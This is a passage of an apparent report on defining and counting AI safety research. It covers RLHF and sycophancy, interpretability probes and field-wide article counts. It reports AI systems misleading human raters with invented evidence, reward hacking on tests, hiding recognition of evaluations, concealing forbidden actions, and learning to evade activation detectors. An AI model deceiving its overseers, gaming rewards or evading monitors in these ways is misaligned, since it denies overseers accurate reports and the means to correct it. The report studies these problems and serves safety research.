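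Counting monitoring as research would also make a company appear to do more safety research whenever it did more dangerous training. If monitoring adds an overhead of 20 percent, a company that doubled its riskiest training would double its monitoring too. It could then report twice as much safety research, even if its researchers had learned nothing new about making models safe.

The case for including monitoring is that a company's willingness to commit resources to safety matters, as well as what it discovers. A company that accepts a large overhead for monitoring but does little original research might be more careful than one that publishes many papers but does not monitor its agents. This is a good reason to publish a figure for monitoring, but not to add it to the figure for research. Readers can add two separate figures to get the total effort, but they cannot split a combined figure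 without the company's records.

### Safety in a securities filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public, is a natural place to look for evidence of its commitment to safety. Statements to investors carry more legal risk than blog posts, which companies can revise whenever they like.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for people's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects.

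These arrangements could affect how much Anthropic spends on safety, but they don't determine which spending counts as safety research. Anthropic's stated purpose includes developing advanced AI, so almost everything it does could serve that purpose, including training a more capable model. Applying the stated-purpose test to the whole company would mean labeling almost its entire budget as safety research.

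American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but not how much went to safety. The total would combine the salaries of people who make models safer with those of people who make them more capable. To report safety spending, a company would have to choose a definition of safety, decide how to count shared training runs and explain whether it had included monitoring.

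Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures where false reporting carries penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large AI developers publish under SB 53, a Californian law, and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully to make sure they weren't lying. They also warn that executives could still deceive the public, and that employees could hide work from their leaders. A company might also choose favourable categories without explicitly lying, for example by classing capabilities research as something else.

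## Classifying preference learning

Preference learning is hard to label because it is often dual-benefit work and because safety researchers disagree about whether it has made AI safer.

### How the training works

The first step in RLHF is to show people many pairs of answers and record which answer in each pair they prefer. For example, if a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it must be, one answer might correct the mistake and the other might go along with it.

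The second step is to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Developers usually link the scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r is an answer's score, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the correction scores 2 and the agreeable answer scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the reward model predicts that people will choose the correction 73 percent of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the scores were reversed, the prediction would be 27 percent. Each time a person chose the correction, training would raise its score and lower the agreeable answer's.

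In the third step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. In theory, the best result under this penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

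where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally corrected the mistake 80 percent of the time and β is 1, it will now do so about 92 percent of the time.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses this relationship in reverse. It calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the trained chatbot is to give that answer than the original chatbot. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets developers train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

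### From simulated robots to chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF before chatbots were a major product. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. They gave two reasons for the work. Many useful tasks, such as scrambling an egg, are hard to describe in a formula, so learning from people's judgements could make machine learning work on more tasks. A system trained on a badly chosen formula might also pursue something its makers did not want.

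OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents preference learning as a step towards safe AI and as the work of the company's safety team. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took a person less than an hour. But another robot, meant to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

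Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that customers were already using. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

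People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. The figure fell to 71 percent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt. This suggests that part of the gain came from getting the model to use abilities it already had. Even so, the product is better for customers because they no longer have to write careful prompts, so the work fits this report's definition of capabilities research.

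InstructGPT also had safety benefits. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the information provided, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was more toxic when asked to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues considered this willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. During training, they had prioritized helpfulness when it conflicted with avoiding harm.

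Ouyang and colleagues distinguished their research from ordinary product development by its purpose. They wrote that companies often tune a model on human data to suit their own needs, whereas their research aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. Under this stated-purpose test, two projects could use the same contractors, customer prompts and algorithm but be classified differently.

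The project's apparent size also depends on the unit used to measure it. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the method helped users more than making the model 100 times larger. Work that uses a small share of compute can therefore have a large effect on a product, whether or not it is labeled safety research.

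### The dispute over RLHF research

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended this line of research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a system might behave well only until it had a chance to do serious damage. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper flaws. Getting the basic method to work allowed researchers to study those flaws and gave them the parts for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help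 a human judge.

Critics replied that RLHF had made chatbots commercially successful and so brought dangerous AI closer. One reader argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy for the public to use and because people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good conversations instead would have had a very similar effect.

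The evidence available to them could not settle this. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and said the difference in quality was modest. But the later model may also have had different training data. His critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic called it commercially unviable. One commenter guessed that it had not been trained with RLHF, but others thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

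Christiano and his critic gave estimates of the harm that were closer than their arguments suggested. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while his critic guessed eight to 16 weeks. Both figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share would be smaller. Christiano estimated the effect of his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 at a few days.

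Christiano also argued that companies would eventually have developed RLHF without safety researchers. A critic replied that if this was true, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if it was false, they were responsible for the commercial boost. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. That is reasonable, but if developing RLHF early gained safety researchers useful years, companies may have gained some of those years too.

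How much a preference learning project adds to the work that would happen anyway depends on its date. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated the area's neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 1 out of 10 for 2020, and expected it to reach zero by 2030. Critch also gave the area only 1 out of 10 for its helpfulness in preventing existential catastrophe. These scores are subjective, as Critch says, but the decline in neglect is plausible given how much companies now want chatbots that people like.

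### Pleasing the graders

Another objection is that preference learning can teach a model to win approval instead of doing the task well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train small language models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then asked people to judge each answer within three minutes and each program within ten.

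Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the answers and by 14 for the programs, while correctness barely changed. People also missed more mistakes. In one experiment on long passages, they accepted 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple checks. A method that detected deliberately implanted misbehaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance here.

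The models had about seven billion parameters and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may differ for a current chatbot. In the programming experiment, the reward also only approximated human judgement, by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests. But real people judged the results, and the errors misled them.

OpenAI had a similar problem in a commercial product in 2025. In April it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, good ratings in trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Users then complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI later withdrew the update. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company said that its changes had together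 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why the same kind of training can reduce or increase sycophancy. In the Great Wall example, the reward model scored the correction 2 and the agreeable answer 1, and training reduced agreement from 20 to about 8 percent. If people had tended to prefer the agreeable answer, the scores might have been reversed, and the same training would then have increased agreement from 20 to about 40 percent.

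To find out how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeable answers had the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreeable answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

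Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. With the reversed scores above, it would be 1, which would make the two scores equal and leave agreement at 20 percent. They proved that this is the smallest change that works, but did not test it in training. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard to detect when a user only hints at a belief.

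*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a choice between two answers leaves out too much of what people value, and that agreement with the user is one of the few features it captures. If so, no number of comparisons would solve the problem. The results of Shapira and colleagues support a narrower conclusion. More choices by the same raters would not help if those raters like being agreed with, but choices by raters who reliably preferred corrections would make the chatbot less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down.

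Preference learning can also repair a reward function that encourages the wrong thing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this using comparisons of a system's behaviour. But the comparisons were simulated from the correct reward, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the raters were fooled.

### Three projects under the six tests

The following projects are invented, but all three could appear in a count of safety papers under a heading such as "alignment training".

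An alignment team at an AI company develops a cheaper algorithm for training chatbots on people's choices. Users prefer the new chatbot's answers to the old one's 58 percent of the time. In its paper, the team says that the algorithm "aligns models with human preferences" and reports no other results.

A university group with no safety funding studies how chatbots exploit reward models. It wants to stop chatbots from misleading people, so it collects 200 pairs of answers in which one is right and the other is wrong but sounds more confident. The reward model scores the wrong answer higher in 70 pairs. When the group trains a chatbot against this reward model, the share of confident wrong answers rises from 20 to 31 percent.

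A safety team at another company builds an assistant that helps people judge programs too long for them to check. The team fears that models will learn to hide faults from their supervisors. It gives raters 100 programs, 40 of which contain a hidden fault. The raters find 14 of the faults on their own and 28 with the assistant, and they wrongly reject about as many good programs with it as without it.

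| Test | Algorithm that raises chat ratings | Study of exploited reward models | Assistant for judging long programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes, if "alignment" is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Subject matter | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Threat model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Net effect | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Additionality | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Organisational home | Yes | No | Yes |

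The algorithm does well on the three tests that are quickest for a reviewer to apply. It fails the threat-model test because the team never says what harm the algorithm would prevent. It fails the net-effect test because its only result is a gain in ratings. The GPT-4o update also had good ratings, and Ren and colleagues found that scores for giving answers people prefer rise with general capability.

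The study of reward models has a much better case for counting as safety research because it identifies a harm and measures it. A reviewer who looked only at who did the work would miss this. Companies could use the findings to build better reward models and so better chatbots, but the study itself shows how training goes wrong. Its additionality is mixed because companies have good reason to fix errors that annoy customers but less reason to look for errors that customers like. Despite its better case, Open Philanthropy would probably have turned it down in 2025 because it doesn't involve human raters making mistakes.

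The assistant is the hardest to classify. It addresses the problem Wen and colleagues found by helping people reject programs that only look correct. But a company could use people's improved judgements to train a model to program better, and it would probably want such a tool anyway once its models wrote programs too long for people to check. Whether the assistant does more for safety than for capability depends on what the company trains with it.

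### A rule for classifiers

The field's name therefore can't settle whether a project is safety research. In his defence of RLHF, Christiano similarly argues that work on it should count as alignment research only if there is a case that it addresses an important failure. One way to apply this to a finished project is to cross out every result about how much people liked the outputs or how well the system did ordinary tasks. If the remaining results show something about a stated harm, the project is safety research. If it also has a substantial result among those crossed out, it is dual-benefit work, and a count should list it separately. If nothing remains, the project is capabilities research.

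By this rule, work on the algorithm that raises chat ratings is capabilities research, and the study of reward models is safety research. Work on the assistant for judging programs is also safety research, because the extra faults it helped people find are unrelated to ratings. If the team then trained a model much better at programming, the larger project would be dual-benefit.

The rule also classifies published work sensibly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) praises it as simpler and more stable than RLHF. Those are capabilities results, even though a developer could use DPO to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. InstructGPT is dual-benefit because it makes up information less often, and that benefit remains after crossing out people's preference for its answers.

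The rule works less well for early research that others build on. Most of the results in the 2017 paper were scores on games and simulated robot tasks, so a strict reviewer would class it as capabilities research, even though it was motivated partly by concern about misaligned goals and later safety work depends on it. That is acceptable when counting research that directly addresses a harm, but a history of AI safety would be hard to follow without the paper. Grantmakers also have to decide before there are any results to cross out. They can ask applicants what they plan to measure besides ratings and ordinary performance, and what result would show that the method had failed to reduce the harm.

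## Classifying interpretability research and tools

Under the rule for preference learning, a reviewer disregards a project's results on ratings and ordinary performance and considers what remains. Much interpretability research reports no results of either kind, and no reduction in harm. For example, a paper might explain how a chatbot adds two numbers without making it safer or better at arithmetic. The reviewer then has to judge the work by what other people could do with it.

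### Three kinds of work

Some interpretability research explains a model's decisions to the people they affect. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that her short credit history counted against her more than her income did. She can then correct any mistake in her records, and the bank can check whether the model discriminates. ETO's definition covers explanations like this, but the Future of Life Institute would want a link to existential catastrophe, which is hard to establish for research on explaining loan decisions.

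Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the team's traditional aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team wanted to break a model into parts they could understand and describe how the parts work together. This work is meant for other researchers and may not benefit anyone else for years.

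Other researchers build tools for inspecting or changing models. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced code and an online demonstration for the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. People who download the code decide how to use it.

The categories overlap. In a Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026), two Barclays analysts discuss how they use mechanistic interpretability to monitor AI. A bank's reasons for doing this may have little to do with the dangers that worry AI safety funders.

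### One probe, three uses

The lie detector that the university team proposed to Open Philanthropy was a probe, which looks for a pattern in a model's activations. One simple way to build a probe is to run the model on examples of honest work and examples of cheating, average the activations for each group, and subtract. If **a** is the model's activation on a new piece of work, then

**d** = average for cheating − average for honest work

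score = **d** · **a**

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the cheating average is (3, 1) and the honest average is (1, 2), so **d** is (2, −1). The cheating average scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and the honest average scores 0, so a reasonable cut-off is 2.5. A new activation of (4, 1) scores 7, so the probe flags it.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found a direction of this kind for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). The researchers started from simple artificial examples of code. To check what the direction meant, they looked for internet passages that scored highly on it and found one about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. The probes caught some cheating that another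 language model missed when reading the model's written reasoning.

Goodfire also reported reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three open models on three common tests. Its examples of reward hacking include reciting a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests, so the models did not necessarily steal the answers that often.

A developer could use the probe to stop a training run when the model starts cheating, which is a safety use if the concern is that models will learn to deceive their overseers. The developer could also use it to find broken or impossible training tasks, and fixing those would probably make the model better at programming as well as more honest.

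Interpretability can also help with ordinary product faults. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, described how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire argues that debugging tools might have helped OpenAI follow up its testers' vague unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI would have had both safety and commercial reasons to do so.

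Finally, a probe can guide training. Goodfire has used one that detects hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. The probe is nearly the same in all these cases, so it makes little sense to label probes as a class, but a reviewer can label the project that uses one.

### What behavioural tests miss

The best argument for counting interpretability as safety research is that a model's behaviour in a test can be misleading. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and if it doesn't mention that it recognised the test, nobody reading its answers will know.

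Anthropic looked for this problem before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was representing.

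According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the descriptions showed the model recognising a test more than 5 percent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those evaluations, the model's output never mentioned it. The method also gave a reading of about 4 percent on ordinary conversations with no test, so results just above 5 percent are weak evidence. But the readings changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic or directly altered the model's awareness of them. Researchers also used the tool to trace spontaneous answers in Russian to badly formatted training data, a fault most people would call a bug.

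Test scores can also mislead when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers sometimes train a model to forget how to carry out cyberattacks, then check that it does badly on an exam about them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models trained this way. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the exam results alone would have suggested that the training had worked.

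These projects easily pass the threat-model test. *Monitoring concepts*, part of a review of AI safety research, identifies a similar harm, hidden misalignment in deployed systems, as the target of monitors that read activations using little compute. It estimates that 50 to 100 full-time staff work on these monitors.

### Why not all of it should count

Interpretability tools are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that the tools can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". A company would be overstating the research if it described finding no misalignment with these tools as proof of safety.

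Some explanations may also be wrong. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the software made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and other popular methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random. Researchers can guard against this by checking that an explanation disappears when they run the same method on an untrained network.

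Poor methods lower the quality of a study of deception, but it is still a study of deception. The weaker candidates for the safety label are projects whose researchers never explain how understanding a model would prevent harm. Saying that understanding is useful isn't enough, because that is true of nearly all science. A paper that catalogues which neurons respond to cats might one day help someone build a monitor or a better image classifier, and a reviewer can't tell which unless the researchers make the case.

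Even projects with a clear safety purpose may not improve on simpler methods. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although the neurons needed no labels and beat keyword searches. Open Philanthropy's 2025 requirement to compare interpretability tools with strong alternatives would have exposed this weakness before anyone relied on them.

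### When interpretability improves models

Findings about how models work have already helped people design more efficient ones. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described *induction heads*, components of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

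A year later Poli, Massaroli and colleagues published *Hyena Hierarchy*, which proposed a more efficient replacement for attention, the mechanism by which a language model compares each word with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so attention requires a lot of compute on long texts. The researchers used small tests of recall and induction, inspired partly by mechanistic interpretability, to identify which properties of attention the replacement had to keep. Their design matched the quality of a standard model with 20 percent less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

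The models were small, and interpretability suggested what to test for but did not supply the design, so the earlier research deserves credit for only part of the saving. The saving is still a real capability gain, and a strict net-effect test of the work on induction heads would have to include that part. *Hyena Hierarchy* itself is plainly capabilities research.

### The dispute over Goodfire

Goodfire wants to use interpretability routinely during training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns from mathematical solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the improvement in mathematics without the slang.

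It begins with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. People or programs can often give these features names, such as "arithmetic" or "pirate speech". Each training example also produces a gradient, which indicates how training would change the model. For each feature k, Goodfire calculates

effect on feature k = average over the text of (activity of k) × (direction of k · gradient)

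A large result means the example strongly influences that feature. Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire says other algorithms can prevent this, though so far they can control only relatively simple behaviour.

Goodfire argues that models learn things from their training data that nobody intended, and that developers now find these by training a model, testing it and trying again. If developers could see what a model was about to learn, they could prevent it from learning something harmful. Goodfire expects the same approach to improve capabilities, with models learning more from fewer examples and getting a "dramatically better return to scale".

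The LessWrong discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* sets out the main objection to using interpretability tools in training. If a developer penalises a bad thought found in a model's activations, training may remove the thought, or it may teach the model to represent it in a form the detector misses. In the second case, the model is no safer and the developer has lost a way to check it. Critics call training against a detector in this way "The Most Forbidden Technique". Some also value the slow cycle of training and testing that Goodfire wants to replace, because training without detectors is less likely to shape a model's internals to look good.

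Goodfire accepts that crude versions fail this way. In its work on hallucinations, the probe therefore reads a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. The copy processes the text the model wrote, so the model can't earn a reward just by rearranging its own activations, though it can still earn one by writing text that fools the probe. Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could even detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

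That is good evidence that training on a probe does not always ruin it. But researchers can check a statement about history in a reference book, and they have no comparable reference for a model's hidden goals, so it would be much harder to notice if the method failed on goals.

Goodfire also suggests keeping separate tools for training and testing, as a teacher sets different questions for homework and the exam. The company admits this is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a frontier model. If all the tools depend on the same assumption about how models store concepts, a model that evades one might evade the others.

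Some participants in the discussion were more sympathetic. One pointed out that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply is different from penalising bad thoughts, but didn't know whether the difference was enough. Another took no position on Goodfire but thought some designs could safely connect interpretability to rewards, and used human compassion as a comparison.

For now, this research is best classified as dual-benefit work. A project would have a stronger case for being classified as safety research if the researchers tested the trained model with a detector that was not used in training, and published the result.

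Goodfire's involvement isn't enough to classify a project as safety research either. Its research list for 2026 includes studies of hallucinations and of models that recognise when they are being tested, but also of genetic variants, Alzheimer's disease and new materials. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors of its models and safeguards. Goodfire's task is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but says it looks a lot like contract work. Some of this work could count as safety research under most definitions, but calling all of it independent safety assessment would be an overstatement.

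### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term effort to fully understand neural networks. The team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within six to 18 months, and to studies of how models think and generalise from their training.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Monitoring models' written reasoning may also become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

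Researchers have found it difficult to explain models completely, but they have had more success turning models' internal activity into text. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The compute used to run these monitors every day should be counted with Anthropic's other safeguards rather than as research.

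Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal and chose problems it could try to solve directly.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what has changed, including more capable models and actual misbehaviour, and a team can sensibly stop a long project when urgent work appears. The announcements therefore don't support the conclusion that the earlier basic research was never really about safety. The changes in direction do show that the path from complete understanding to safer models was longer than many people had hoped, so reviewers should ask new basic projects for a more specific argument than the one they accepted in, say, 2021.

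Relabelling old papers according to whether their findings held up would cause other problems. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that much of the field, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That belief was a major reason for building sparse autoencoders, but Cammarata now thinks most neurons are understandable without them. If Cammarata is right, some influential research was based on a mistake, but its purpose and subject have not changed.

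Cammarata also found that ordinary architectural improvements made the last layer of an old image model far easier to interpret. Engineers had made those improvements to help networks learn, but they would count as safety research if judged only by their later effects. It is better to label a paper by the harm its authors named and the evidence they had when they wrote it, and to record later uses separately. Papers that named no harm can go into a basic research category, which readers can include or leave out.

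### Labelling a software library

A general software library has no result of its own to classify. Its makers may have built it to find deception, but a company can use the same code to fix a chatbot's spelling. Sellers may also have several purposes in mind. Goodfire, for example, sells versions of its platform, Silico, for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision.

Labelling tools by who uses them is only a little better, because it has the same weaknesses as the organisational-home test. Labelling them by measured use comes closest to what a total of safety spending is meant to include, provided somebody records what each job was for.

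Suppose a library costs $500,000 a year, with $400,000 going to its developers and $100,000 to the chips people run it on. In one year, it supports 50 projects that use a total of 100,000 chip hours. The developers' time depends more on how many projects need help than on how long each one runs, so it makes sense to split their pay equally among the projects and the chip bill by the hours each project uses.

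| Use in the logs | Projects | Chip hours | Share of pay | Share of chip bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for deception or cheating | 15 | 10,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | $130,000 |
| Fixing product faults | 20 | 30,000 | $160,000 | $30,000 | $190,000 |
| Making training more efficient | 10 | 50,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| Not recorded | 5 | 10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

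The safety share is $130,000, or 26 percent. It could be as high as 36 percent if all the unrecorded projects were about safety, so an accurate report would give the range. Some of the product faults might also be harmful enough to qualify, but a reviewer would need to read those entries to decide.

Suppose an interpretability library cost $500,000 to build and was used in 50 projects, 30 of them run by safety teams. Labelling by purpose would count the full $500,000 as safety spending if the developers built the library for safety. Labelling by users would count 60 percent, or $300,000. Dividing the cost by chip hours would count only $50,000, because the efficiency projects ran long jobs and the safety teams used just 10 percent of the hours.

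Few libraries have logs this good. After Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code, anyone could run it on a private computer without telling them. A public demonstration can record visits, but its visitors are probably more often students and curious researchers than engineers at AI companies. Download counts are even less useful, since an automated system may download the same package hundreds of times a day. The maintainers could ask a random sample of users what they did with the library, though companies may refuse to answer.

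The logs can also be used to divide costs, but they don't measure benefits. One audit that stopped the release of a dangerous model could matter more than the other 49 projects together. And a grantmaker has to decide whether to fund a library before anyone has used it. The grantmaker can accept a stated safety purpose at first, ask the developers to record uses where privacy allows, and correct the amount it reports as safety spending a year later.

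## Turning labels into field totals

Nobody can read every paper about AI, so anyone who wants a total for the field has to choose a *corpus*, the collection of papers to search, and a *classifier*, the person or program that applies the definition of safety to each paper. To turn the total into a share, they also need a denominator, such as all the AI papers in the corpus. Careful researchers can make different choices and get very different shares for the same years.

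### ETO's count of articles

The broadest count comes from ETO, CSET's observatory. ETO's *Documentation* describes a corpus of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. Software removes duplicates, so a paper's preprint and journal version normally count once, under the earlier year. The safety count covers only English-language articles and misses anything companies keep private.

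To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not, using ETO's definition, which covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, among other topics. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of labels matched 75 percent of the time.

ETO then assembled 83 rules to label articles automatically. Sixty-nine looked for particular words, patterns or dates, and 14 relied on groups of similarly worded articles. A rule might label an article as safety research if its abstract mentioned "adversarial examples". ETO kept a rule only if at least 74 percent of its labels matched the staff's.

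The rules contradicted one another on about a tenth of the articles. Software combined their results into one provisional label per article, including thousands of articles that nobody had read. ETO then trained a statistical model on the provisional labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in the corpus.

ETO checked the model against staff labels it had set aside. *Precision*, the fraction of articles labelled as safety research by the model that meet the definition, was 73.1 percent. *Sensitivity*, the fraction of true safety articles that the model labels, was 79.8 percent. In a sample containing 100 true safety articles, the model would find about 80 and wrongly label about 29 others.

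The date-based rules are a weakness in a count that people use to measure growth. If a rule treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the measured growth comes from the rule.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports the best-known result, about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 percent of AI research. Safety research grew by 312 percent over the period, but the rest of AI research grew too. Safety's share is larger when measured by citations, at about 3.5 percent, because the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

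### Newer data from ETO

ETO has since moved its figures forward a year, to cover 2019 through 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles, or 21 percent, by authors at American organisations and 6,772, or 12 percent, by authors at Chinese ones. Dividing either count by its percentage gives a total of about 56,000 articles.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research, which implies a total of about two million AI articles. Safety's new share would then be about 2.8 percent. That doesn't show a rise from 2 percent, because all these figures are rounded. The earlier release counted 45,000 safety articles as 2 percent of the field, which implies a total of about 2.25 million, larger than the new total even though the field was growing.

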